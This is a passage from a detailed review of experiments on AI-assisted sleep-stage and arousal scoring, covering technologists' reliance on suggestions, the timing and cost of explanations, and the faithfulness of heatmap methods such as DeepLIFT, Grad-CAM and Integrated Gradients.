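Almost all of the unmarked N3 errors were epochs that the software had scored as N2. A technologist reviewing only the marked stretches would miss them, and the results would understate the patient's deep sleep. Kang and colleagues used one EEG channel and trained their model on only 20 people, so current software should do better. Some of the errors may be defensible readings. Still, a laboratory that adopts selective review needs to know its own error rate among unmarked epochs for each stage. A technologist could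 estimate it by checking 50 randomly chosen unmarked epochs from each night, but this would take four to eight of the ten minutes saved.

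## Sixteen technologists score with suggested stages

Two of the three technologists Holm and colleagues interviewed about grey areas worried that the software's suggestions affected their judgement. The same research group measured this influence in a 2025 experiment called ScoreCraft, in which 16 technologists scored an hour of sleep with and without suggested stages. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. Whether they believed a suggestion came from a person or an AI made no clear difference. None of the suggestions came with a reason, so the results are a baseline that explanations would have to improve on.

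### One hour of sleep, scored four times

Holm and colleagues recruited technologists by emailing 49 connected with the Sleep Revolution project, advertising at two European conferences and using a professional society's newsletter. The 16 volunteers were mostly European, but some worked in Australia and Guatemala.

All sixteen technologists scored the same hour of one person's sleep. That person wore conventional laboratory equipment and a self-applied home set at the same time. The self-applied set records from the forehead and around the eyes and has no chin electrode, so the technologists had to judge muscle tone from the eye electrodes. Most had never scored such a recording. The researchers chose an hour (120 epochs) with clean signals and many changes of stage.

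After a short tutorial, each technologist scored the hour from each recording, in random order, and scored both again a week later. In one of the two sessions for each recording, half of the epochs came with a suggested stage. A scientist emoji marked half of these suggestions as human, and a robot emoji marked the other half as AI.

In fact, every suggestion came from one human technologist, who scored both recordings without knowing that they were from the same person. The researchers then changed 20% of the suggestions to mistakes that technologists often make, based on the disagreements that Nikkonen and colleagues had recorded. Holm's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the substitutions: Wake became N1, N1 became N2, N2 became N3, and both N3 and REM became N2. Because the suggestions labelled as the robot's and the scientist's were of the same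 quality, any consistent difference in how technologists treated them would come from the label.

A suggestion counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of the 16 technologists when they scored the conventional recording without suggestions. The one technologist's original scores matched that vote on only 76% of epochs. With the planted mistakes added, 32% of the suggestions were wrong on the conventional recording and 42% on the self-applied one.

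### Right and wrong suggestions

The table shows how often the technologists' own scores matched the majority vote.

| Suggestion | Conventional recording | Self-applied recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong | 82.1% | 74.2% |

On the conventional recording, the odds of a match were 62% lower with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.59). The gap was significantly larger on the self-applied recording. Holm and colleagues suggest that technologists relied more on the suggestions there because the signals were unfamiliar. The scoring rules for self-applied recordings are also less settled, so technologists have less basis for questioning a suggestion.

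Even so, the technologists rejected most of the wrong suggestions. On the conventional recording, they still chose the majority's stage 82% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so they accepted at most 18% of the wrong suggestions. The Korean technologists apparently noticed little more than a quarter of their software's mistakes. But they worked mainly from EEG, on short segments and isolated epochs, and other people had set the reference scores. The ScoreCraft technologists had a continuous hour, more signals and a reference based on their own votes.

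### Hard epochs and wrong suggestions

The table probably overstates both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, because wrong suggestions fell more often on hard epochs. Suppose that suggestions have no influence, and that technologists match the majority on 92% of scores for 80 easy epochs and 72% for 40 hard ones, or about 85% overall. If the technologist who supplied the suggestions agreed with the majority on all of the easy epochs and none of the hard ones, accuracy would still be 92% with correct suggestions and 72% with wrong ones.

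The planted mistakes avoid this problem if the researchers placed them at random, but only some of the wrong suggestions were planted. On the conventional recording, 32% of suggestions were wrong and 20% were planted mistakes, so more than a third of the wrong suggestions were a colleague's genuine reading of the epoch. On the self-applied recording, more than half were. Some of those readings may have been reasonable, since the majority vote was based on the conventional signals and the forehead signals can look different.

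Each technologist scored every epoch in two sessions, one with suggestions and one without. The researchers could therefore have compared the two sets of scores for each epoch and reported results for the planted mistakes separately, but the paper includes neither analysis.

### The overall effect on accuracy and time

A laboratory can't show only the correct suggestions, so the overall effect matters more to it than either row of the table. On the self-applied recording, suggestions lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 78.3% (P=.006). On the conventional recording, suggestions did not significantly change accuracy (P=.73).

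The drop on the self-applied recording is hard to reconcile with the table. If 58% of suggestions were correct, the table's figures give an average accuracy of about 82%, slightly better than with no suggestions. The odds ratios that Holm and colleagues publish imply that accuracy with wrong suggestions was about 64%, not the table's 74.2%. That would bring the average to about 78%, which fits the reported drop. Wrong suggestions on unfamiliar recordings may therefore have reduced accuracy by closer to 17 percentage points than to seven.

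Suggestions also slowed the technologists slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0 seconds per epoch on the conventional recording (P=.04) and from 2.0 to 2.1 on the self-applied one (P=.004). An extra 0.1 seconds per epoch adds about a minute and a half over a 960-epoch night. Holm and colleagues nevertheless estimate that suggestions would save 17 minutes on a conventional night that takes two hours to score. They base this on technologists scoring epochs 0.3 seconds faster when the suggestion was correct than when it was wrong. Compared with no suggestion, a correct one saved only about 0.1 seconds on the conventional recording and added about 0.1 seconds on the self-applied one.

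Reviewing a full night at two seconds per epoch would take 32 minutes, about as long as the Dutch technologists needed to stage a night by hand. Spending one more second per epoch reading an explanation would add 16 minutes.

### Agreement between technologists

Holm and colleagues compared each technologist with the majority vote, but did not report whether suggestions made the technologists agree more with each other. The Dutch experiment by Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman suggests they would. Correcting the software's answers raised agreement modestly for sleep stages and much more for leg movements, where kappa went from 0.72 to 0.91.

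The researchers planted mistakes in ScoreCraft's suggested stages, which makes it possible to check how much of any added agreement is on shared errors. If they changed a suggestion from N2 to N3, and more technologists chose N3 with the suggestion than without it, the added agreement on N3 is agreement on a planted error.

### What an explanation would have to add

A useful explanation would keep the benefit of correct suggestions and reduce the harm of wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because an explanation can raise accuracy just by making every suggestion more persuasive.

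If the software is right on 80 of 100 epochs and wrong on 20, technologists shown suggestions alone would score about 89 epochs correctly, at the table's rates for the conventional recording. They would make between three and four mistakes on the 20 epochs with wrong suggestions. An explanation that made the suggestions more convincing might raise technologists' accuracy to 97% on epochs with correct suggestions but lower it to 60% on those with wrong ones. They would then score nearly 90 epochs correctly, a slight improvement, but make eight mistakes on the 20 epochs with wrong suggestions. An explanation that exposed the software's mistakes might instead raise accuracy on those 20 epochs to 95% and change nothing else, for a total of between 91 and 92 correct.

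A test of explanations therefore needs a comparison group that sees suggestions without explanations, and separate results for correct and incorrect suggestions. The Korean test had both, and explanations did not significantly help scorers catch errors.

### The scientist and the robot

When suggestions on the conventional recording were correct, technologists were right 93.6% of the time under the robot label and 90.4% under the scientist label. On the self-applied recording, they were right less often under the robot label (86.8%) than under the scientist label (91.0%). The label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in either recording.

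A technologist who favoured AI would accept more of its suggestions, right or wrong, which would raise accuracy when the robot's suggestions were correct and lower it when they were wrong. The best test of bias is therefore whether a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more when it was labelled as the robot's. An odds ratio below 1 would mean that it did, and the estimate was 1.06, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.72. This is good evidence against a very strong preference for either source, but it does not rule out a modest one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis appears to treat more than 2,000 scores as independent when they came from 16 people and one hour of sleep.

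The label may have affected how long technologists hesitated. On the conventional recording, they spent 2.9 seconds on wrong suggestions from the scientist and 2.2 seconds on those from the robot. On the self-applied recording, they spent 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. Holm and colleagues infer from this that technologists examine AI more closely when the recording is unfamiliar. However, they report an overall average of 2.2 seconds for wrong suggestions on the self-applied recording, which is impossible if the averages for the two labels were 2.5 and 3.0.

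### Distrust in interviews and behaviour in tests

Most of the Korean technologists said they delete automated scores and start again, but they were complaining about software that makes mistakes and gives no reasons. In ScoreCraft, the robot made no more mistakes than the scientist, which may explain the absence of a clear bias. A technologist can also dislike automated scoring in general and still accept "N2" on an epoch that plainly contains a spindle.

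People who say they trust AI advice less can also make decisions that show no bias against it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI (P=.001), but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice made them much less accurate, and 28% of them gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received it.

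The AI label sometimes changes decisions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same materials, physicians were more accurate when advice carried the label, although they rated its quality about the same either way. Physicians' stated opinions of a source are a poor guide to how they will use its advice, so interviews can't replace a test like ScoreCraft.

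ScoreCraft can't replace the interviews either. Holm concludes in the thesis that technologists have "no issue working" where AI assists with scoring, which goes well beyond what the experiment measured. The technologists could not turn the suggestions off, and no patient depended on the result. Holm and colleagues asked in a questionnaire afterwards whether the suggestions had felt helpful, but do not report the answers.

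The volunteers are also unlikely to represent the technologists who distrust automation most. Only six of the 13 who answered the questionnaire were recruited through emails to 49 Sleep Revolution technologists, and someone who routinely deletes automated scores has little reason to volunteer for a study of suggestions. One hour of clean recording gives technologists little chance to learn a program's recurring errors, as one Korean technologist did after noticing that software misclassified sweat artefacts as slow waves. Researchers would need to include every technologist in a laboratory, use real software and follow them for weeks to find out whether distrust changes how people review.

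## Eight German scorers compare explained and unexplained arousal detections

ScoreCraft gave no reasons for its suggestions. In a German experiment, eight technologists worked with both explained and unexplained suggestions. The software suggested arousals, which are brief awakenings visible in the EEG, rather than sleep stages. Kraft and colleagues report in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that explanations improved performance by about 30% when technologists used them to check their own scoring. That figure compares two different recordings, and about half of it reflects how the software did on each. The technologists liked the explanations, which roughly doubled the scoring time, but there is only weak evidence that the explanations improved their scoring.

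### Reviewing arousals and reviewing stages

The AASM manual defines an arousal as an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of sleep. During REM sleep, chin muscle tone must also rise. Physicians use the arousal index, the number of arousals per hour of sleep, to judge how fragmented a patient's sleep is.

Reviewing arousals is much like reviewing stages. The same technologist scores both from the same recording, using the same manual, and must decide whether the signals support what the software marked. The two scores also depend on each other. An arousal can end a run of N2, and *State-of-the-art sleep arousal detection evaluated on a comprehensive clinical dataset* points out that an arousal of more than about 15 seconds would turn the epoch into Wake.

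Staging software assigns a stage to every epoch, while arousal software marks only certain moments. A technologist can quickly reject false marks but has to search the rest of the recording for arousals the software missed.

Technologists also agree less about arousals than about stages. *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten technologists who had scored the same 50 nights. The median F1 between them was 0.57 when overlapping marks counted as the same arousal. A new model reached a median of 0.61 against the same ten people, so software can now match technologists slightly better than they match each other.

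### Help from the start or in a second pass

Most of the eight technologists worked for companies that provide sleep diagnostics to hospitals and laboratories. All had at least four years' experience, and more than half had over ten. Many others declined to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise. The eight who agreed may therefore be friendlier to AI than their colleagues.

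The software came from the group's earlier work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2024), in *ALPEC*, trained a neural network on recordings from Klinikum Esslingen, a German hospital. They wanted it to miss few arousals, because a technologist can deal with a false suggestion more easily than review a whole night for missed ones. They therefore chose the threshold for suggesting an arousal that gave the best F2 score:

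$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of suggestions that are correct, and $R$ is recall, the share of real arousals that the software finds. F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does. With a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.96, F1 is 0.51 and F2 is 0.71. The resulting confidence threshold was low, so the software suggested an arousal wherever its confidence reached 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

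Each technologist worked under four conditions, in an order that varied from person to person. In two conditions, the suggestions were on the screen from the start. In the other two, the technologist first scored the recording alone and then reviewed it with the suggestions. Within each pair, the help was black-box (suggestions only) for one recording and white-box (suggestions with explanations) for the other. Technologists could accept a suggestion, move it, ignore it or mark an arousal of their own. They scored each recording up to 1 a.m., after about three hours of sleep.

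### Relevance marks and the confidence trace

The table lists the explanations in the white-box conditions and how the technologists rated them afterwards.

| Explanation | What it showed | Mean rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trace | The model's confidence at every moment, with a line at the threshold | 8.5 |
| Relevance marks | The parts of the signals that contributed most to one suggestion | 8.4 |
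| Global chart | The 20 channels that mattered most to the model overall | 7.1 |
| Onset line | The likeliest starting point within the suggested range | 6.9 |
| Confidence bar | The highest confidence reached for one suggestion | 6.5 |

The relevance marks came from DeepLIFT, a method that compares the model's output for the patient's signals with its output for a reference input. Suppose the output is 0.8 for the patient and 0.1 for the reference. DeepLIFT divides the difference of 0.7 among the data points, and those in the breathing channels might total 0.4, those in the pulse 0.2 and those in the EEG 0.1. The saliency highlights in the Korean tool measured only how sensitive the output was to each data point.

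The division depends on the choice of reference. Researchers often use black pixels for a picture, but a sleep recording has no obvious equivalent. Kraft and colleagues used random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They accept that this may distort the explanations for some channels, and add that unfaithful explanations would at least test whether technologists notice. Some distortion seems likely, because they had rescaled the channels computed from other signals to run from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside that range.

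For each suggestion, the technologist saw the ten most relevant channels over a 60-second window, with blue dots on points whose relevance exceeded a threshold. A menu offered brief, medium and detailed versions. The display left out negative relevance, so the technologist could see what had counted towards an arousal but not against it, a limitation similar to the Korean tool's.

The confidence trace is simpler and covers more of the recording. It shows a technologist whether a suggestion barely cleared the threshold or far exceeded it, and where the confidence rose almost to the threshold without producing a suggestion. It doesn't show why the confidence rose.

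The technologists had all five explanations at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Two reference standards

For the two second-pass recordings, the researchers compared each technologist's unaided scoring with the same person's scoring after seeing the suggestions, combining the black-box and white-box results. They used two references, the hospital's clinical labels and a consensus that an algorithm built from those labels and the eight technologists' unaided scores. The algorithm grouped marks that were close together in time and gave more weight to people who seemed reliable.

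| | Clinical labels | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the two recordings | 160 | 76 |
| F1, technologists alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| F1, technologists with help | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| F1, software alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

All eight technologists improved when scored against the clinical labels, and their average gain was statistically significant (P=.012), but they showed no significant gain when scored against the consensus (P=.92).

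Both results arose because the technologists marked more arousals after seeing the suggestions, an average of 154 compared with 107 when working alone. Of the net 47 additional marks, about 30 matched a clinical label, but only about 13 matched a consensus arousal. Recall therefore rose against both references. Precision fell against the consensus but rose slightly against the clinical labels, which contain more than twice as many arousals.

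Neither reference is neutral. The software was trained on the same hospital's labels, though for other patients, so following its suggestions brings a technologist closer to that hospital's scoring habits. The consensus favours unaided work, because each technologist's own first-pass marks helped decide which arousals counted. It also rests on very little agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11. The kappa is low partly because it covers only moments that at least two people marked, which leaves out the long stretches where everyone agreed there was no arousal.

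The standard deviation of the scorers' F1 scores against the clinical labels fell from 0.09 to 0.05. This greater consistency may be worthwhile in itself for a laboratory that wants its technologists to score alike. But some of the improvement may have come from looking at the recording twice, because nobody made a second pass without the software.

### Where the 30% comes from

Kraft and colleagues compared the four conditions by dividing the technologists' F1 by the software's F1 on the same recording. All figures use the clinical labels.

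| Condition | Software alone | Technologists with help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, black-box | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start, white-box | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Second pass, black-box | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Second pass, white-box | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

In the second pass, the ratio was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without, a 30% advantage. The technologists' actual F1 was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, an advantage of about 13%. The rest of the 30% advantage comes from the software doing worse on the recording with explanations.

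The researchers used the ratio because the software's performance varied between recordings, which would make raw scores unfair to compare. This is reasonable if recordings that are hard for the software are equally hard for people. If they aren't, the ratio can show an advantage that doesn't exist. A technologist who ignored the software and had an F1 of 0.50 on both second-pass recordings would have ratios of 0.76 and 0.67, so explanations would appear to improve performance by 14%.

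When the technologists had help from the start, the ratio was 8% higher with explanations than without, a difference that was not significant, while their F1 was four points lower. The researchers caution that a high ratio means technologists stayed close to the software's suggestions, which may reflect trust or compliance rather than improvement.

Each condition used a single recording, the same one for all eight technologists, which is a problem for both measures. The researchers tried to pick recordings on which the software performed similarly, and over full nights its F1 was 0.73 and 0.72 on the two second-pass recordings. But over the hours that the technologists scored, and with a stricter rule for matching arousals, its F1 was 0.66 and 0.75.

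The 30% difference was statistically significant (P=.047), but the test only shows that these eight people tended to have a higher ratio on one patient's recording than on another's. Explanations could have caused that, but so could differences between the two patients. Varying the order of the conditions does not rule out this second possibility. With eight technologists and four recordings, the researchers could have used every recording twice in every condition, which would have largely removed the problem without extra scoring.

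### Counting arousals

Physicians usually work with the arousal index rather than individual marks, so the researchers also compared the number of arousals with the clinical labels. The timing of the help affected this measure, but explanations had no significant effect.

Technologists counted too few arousals in all four conditions. The typical shortfall was 43% with black-box help from the start and 14% with white-box help in a second pass. A patient with 60 arousals in three hours of sleep has a true arousal index of 20 per hour. A 43% shortfall would lower the measured index to about 11, and a 14% shortfall would lower it to about 17. Averaged over both kinds of help, the shortfall was 24 percentage points smaller when help came in a second pass rather than from the start (P=.023). The effect of explanations was not statistically significant (P=.60).

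The researchers also calculate that the technologists' counting error, relative to the software's, was about four times smaller in the second pass. This ratio, too, depends on how well the software performs. If technologists miscount by 20 arousals, their error is half the software's when the software is off by 40, but twice the software's when it is off by 10. The shortfall avoids this problem, but it still compares two recordings with two others.

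A fairer test of explanations is how much each technologist's count improved between the first and second pass over the same recording. The average error fell from 35 arousals to 21 with explanations and from 31 to 27 without them. The larger drop favours explanations, but neither improvement was significant (P=.46 for both), and confirming an effect of this size would take more than eight people.

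A second pass raises the count because technologists use it almost entirely to add arousals. Half of them deleted nothing when reviewing with explanations, and only one deleted anything when reviewing without them. They had first marked fewer arousals than the clinical labels, so adding more brought them closer to those labels. But they had already marked about 40% more than the consensus, and the second pass raised their count to double the consensus number. The benefit of the later timing therefore depends on the clinical labels being right.

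### Showing the answer later in other specialties

In other areas of medicine, people who commit to an answer first tend to rely less on the software. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the software's answer agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also found it less useful, but took no longer. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct.

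Clinicians aren't generally more accurate when they see the AI's answer later, either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they used AI as a first opinion and 82% when they used it as a second opinion, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher.

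The German technologists seem to be an exception, since they accepted many suggestions in the second pass. This is probably because adding an arousal they may simply have missed didn't require reversing an earlier decision. They hardly ever deleted an arousal, which would have meant admitting a mistake. Staging is more like the X-ray task, because after a first pass every epoch has a stage that the technologist chose, and accepting a different one means changing that decision. A second pass may therefore correct fewer errors in stages than in arousals.

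### The time cost

The median time with help from the start was 18 minutes without explanations and 36 minutes with them. When help came in a second pass, the medians were 38 and 66 minutes respectively, including the first pass, which scorers did without help.

Explanations added 18 minutes in one comparison and 28 in the other, for about three hours of sleep. The software averaged 105 suggestions per second-pass recording, so 28 minutes is about 16 seconds per suggestion. Technologists often score an entire epoch in less time.

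These times probably overstate how much time explanations would add in routine work. The researchers required participants to engage with the explanations, and observed that participants sped up once they were familiar with them. A technologist in ordinary practice could open the relevance marks only for doubtful suggestions. Some of the time difference may also come from differences between the recordings.

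The technologists' impressions of speed were unreliable. One said that scoring with explanations "went much faster" because the software had marked everything important. This person scored 1.5 times as fast with explanations as without them when help was available from the start, but about half as fast in the second pass.

### Liking the explanations

The technologists rated white-box help higher in every respect.

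| Mean rating out of 10 | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Trust in the suggestions | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Confidence while working | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Ease of checking suggestions | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The scorers rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4 on average, slightly below their trust in the explained suggestions. All eight said the explanations helped them check suggestions. Six preferred the medium level of detail, two the detailed version and none the brief one. These preferences might change if they had to score a full night's recording.

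Six of the eight preferred to have help from the start, although their counts were closer to the clinical labels after a second pass. One cited confidence and speed. Another thought starting with the software was easier for experienced technologists but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". The researchers had assumed that false suggestions would be acceptable if scorers missed fewer arousals, but four of the eight disagreed and wanted a higher threshold for suggestions. "Too many false arousals," one complained.

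Seven of the eight scorers said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes. The researchers conclude that explanations are a prerequisite for clinical adoption, but the answers don't support a claim that strong because the question was about the whole system. In a later thesis, *Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, the lead researcher, Kraft (2026), writes more cautiously that explanations often increase trust and acceptance but don't automatically improve the performance of people working with AI.

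### The technologist who trusted the software most

One technologist described the software's arousals as "95% correctly marked". On the two second-pass recordings, 62% of the software's suggestions matched the clinical labels and 35% matched the consensus. Working alone, the technologist had marked 212 arousals, about twice the average, and had 311 after the second pass. The technologist's F1 against the consensus was 0.39 both before and after the second pass, the lowest of the group.

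In the black-box condition with help from the start, the same technologist looked only at the software's suggestions and accepted nearly all of them. The session took five minutes, compared with a median of 18. The technologist's count was the most accurate in that condition because the software happened to do well on that recording, which the technologist could not have known in advance. On a recording where the software missed many arousals, the same method would have missed them too.

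Explaining each suggestion more fully would not have prevented this, because the software puts no relevance marks on arousals it misses. The confidence trace might have helped, since it continues between suggestions, but scorers did not have it in the black-box condition.

### Breathing and pulse in place of the EEG

The global chart ranked abdominal breathing movements first, pulse second and chest breathing movements third. None of these can establish an arousal under the manual, which requires a change in the EEG. The technologists nevertheless rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10 on average, and all eight said they understood them completely.

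The model may really have relied on these signals. Kraft and colleagues had earlier trained a version without EEG, eye or muscle channels that reached an F2 of 0.62. A version with only one EEG channel reached 0.65, and the version the technologists used, with most channels, reached 0.73. Breathing and pulse are informative because an interrupted breath often ends in an arousal, and an arousal can speed up the heart. But the same channels can also change without an arousal. One technologist noticed that the software responded to periodic leg movements and pointed out that these "don't always lead to an arousal".

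The chart may also be partly wrong because its reference was noise. In an appendix, the researchers examined one arousal with both DeepLIFT and a second method, GradientSHAP. Both ranked a muscle channel, abdominal breathing and an eye channel highest. They agreed least about when the pulse had mattered, although pulse ranked second in the chart the technologists saw.

Some technologists noticed the mismatch with the rules. One wrote that the software's data "differs greatly from the data that an evaluator normally pays attention to", and another wanted the software to prioritize increases in EEG frequency. The high plausibility rating could mean that most technologists judged whether the marked change in breathing or pulse was real, which it usually would be, rather than whether it met the definition of an arousal.

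Measuring the EEG directly is a better way to check whether software follows the rule. Pitkänen and colleagues did this for their model, which uses one EEG channel, chin muscle tone and nasal airflow. The frequencies mentioned in the manual were stronger in the arousals the model detected than in those it missed. The model's confidence also rose with the number of technologists who had marked the same arousal, so a reviewer could learn something from its confidence trace about how colleagues would score the arousal. Kraft and colleagues suggest that their own tool always show an EEG channel in the explanation, even when its relevance is low, so that the technologist can check the one signal that the definition requires.

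## Heatmaps that experts rejected and models built on the scoring rules

The German arousal tool often marked breathing and pulse, which can't establish an arousal under the manual. Heatmaps for sleep staging can have the same problem. In *AI Generalisation Gap in Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026) showed medical experts heatmaps from a model that performed badly on stroke patients. The experts found that many highlights had little to do with the sleep stage. Either the model used the wrong parts of the signal or the heatmaps misrepresented which parts it used, and the inspection can't establish which. Other researchers have built models around waveforms and rules that technologists already know. These explanations usually reduce accuracy by no more than a few points, but there is very little evidence on whether they help anyone review a score.

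### The stroke patients

Bose and colleagues trained a neural network on one central EEG channel from 329 typical sleepers in the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large community study. It correctly scored 87.8% of epochs from other people in the same group. When they ran it on recordings of 100 stroke patients in Bangalore, 61% of whom had moderate or severe sleep apnea, its accuracy fell to 55.1%.

The same kind of network reached 74.7% when trained on some stroke patients and tested on others. Training on stroke patients therefore recovered about 20 of the 33 lost points. Stroke may not account for all 20, because the two sets of recordings also came from different laboratories and scorers, and retraining adapts a network to those differences too.

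To see what had gone wrong, Bose and colleagues made heatmaps for every epoch from four randomly chosen patients, using the network trained on typical sleepers. The experts expected highlights on spindles, K-complexes or fading alpha waves, but many highlights fell on widespread slowing of the EEG, short bursts of delta waves, or artefacts from movement and electrodes. The mismatch was worst in REM and around the change from N1 to N2.

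### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a trace showing where in the signal it responded. Grad-CAM gives each filter a weight, adds up the weighted traces and sets anything negative to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(t)} \qquad\qquad L(t) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(t)\right)$$

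Here $y$ is the network's score for the chosen stage, $A_k(t)$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average amount by which the score would rise if the filter responded slightly more. The software then stretches $L(t)$ to the length of the epoch and displays it as colour.

Suppose a network with two filters and three positions scores an epoch as N2. One filter responds to spindles, with values of 0, 4 and 1, and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to muscle noise, with values of 3, 0 and 2, and has a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums are −0.6, 2.0 and 0.1. Grad-CAM sets the negative sum to zero, so the heatmap shows nothing at the start, a strong highlight in the middle and almost nothing at the end. The reviewer can't see that the noise at the start counted against N2.

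Bose and colleagues' network uses nine epochs to score the middle one, so a heatmap of that epoch alone can leave out the most important evidence. If that evidence is a K-complex in an earlier epoch, an expert would reasonably call any highlight in the middle epoch irrelevant.

### What the experts' inspection can show

An inspection like this is useful for finding problems to test. If the heatmaps repeatedly highlight electrode artefacts, researchers should check whether those artefacts change the score. But Bose and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or what share of the highlights those experts judged irrelevant. They also report no similar inspection for the typical sleepers, so the heatmaps might look just as odd for people whose sleep the network scores well.

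A technologist who accepted scores with sensible heatmaps and rejected the rest would have misjudged two of the published epochs. In one, the network chose the correct stage although the highlights were in irrelevant places. In the other, the highlights were closer to the relevant waveforms, but the stage was wrong.

Some of the "irrelevant" activity may be EEG slowing caused by brain damage. A network trained on typical sleepers learns that slow waves indicate deep sleep, so it may have responded to slow waves that have a different cause in these patients. A technologist could act on that explanation much more easily than on a general warning that the heatmap looks wrong.

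Bose and colleagues report that the network trained on stroke patients focused better on meaningful features. They illustrate this with one correctly scored N2 epoch containing a K-complex and spindles, which is not enough to show a general improvement.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what an expert would cite and faithful if it reflects what the model used, and it can be either without the other. Gagliardi and colleagues make a similar distinction between comprehensible and faithful explanations, and consider comprehensible ones more suitable for physicians.

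Suppose a network scores an epoch as N2 with a probability of 0.80, and the heatmap highlights a spindle. A researcher replaces the spindle with ordinary background activity and runs the network again, and the probability of N2 falls only to 0.78. The heatmap was plausible but not faithful, because the network would have scored the epoch as N2 without the spindle.

In another epoch, the network gives Wake a probability of 0.70 and the heatmap highlights a burst of electrode noise. When the researcher removes the noise, the probability of Wake drops to 0.20 and N1 becomes the most likely stage. This heatmap is faithful but implausible, and it is the more useful of the two because it shows the technologist that the score depends on noise.

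The experts in Bangalore judged whether the heatmaps looked plausible. Bose and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the wrong features, but this follows only if the heatmaps accurately showed which features the network used. Removing the highlighted stretches and rerunning the network would have been a better test, though an imperfect one, because a network can also respond to the unnatural signal left by the removal.

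### Five heatmap methods and sleep apnea

*Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM with four other methods. These include plain saliency, which the Korean tool also used; DeepLIFT, which the German arousal tool used; and a version of SHAP that compares each epoch with 20 others from the same person.

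The fourth, Integrated Gradients, starts from a flat line and fades in the real EEG over 50 steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the network's output is to each data point. It averages these sensitivities and multiplies them by the voltage:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \times \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{\partial F\left(\frac{k}{50}\,x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the EEG at point $i$ and $F$ is the network's output. The gradual fade helps when the network is already certain. If its score for N2 rises with the size of a spindle up to 10 microvolts and then levels off, plain saliency gives a 30-microvolt spindle a value of zero, because a slightly larger spindle would change nothing. Integrated Gradients also counts the early steps, when the spindle did raise the score.

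The researchers tested the methods on 20 healthy adults and on 100 people from Duke University, whom they divided into four groups by breathing events per hour. For each stage, they chose a frequency band from the manual, such as alpha for Wake or delta for N3, and traced its strength through the epoch. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between that trace and the heatmap, where 1 means the two rise and fall in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

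The table gives the average correlation over the five stages, calculated from the published results.

| | Healthy adults | Under 5 events per hour | 5–14 | 15–29 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Saliency | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
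| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Staging accuracy | 87% | 76% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

Integrated Gradients had the highest average correlation in every group, but its correlations were weak. A rank correlation of 0.14 means that the ranking of the heatmap values accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ranking of the band's strength.

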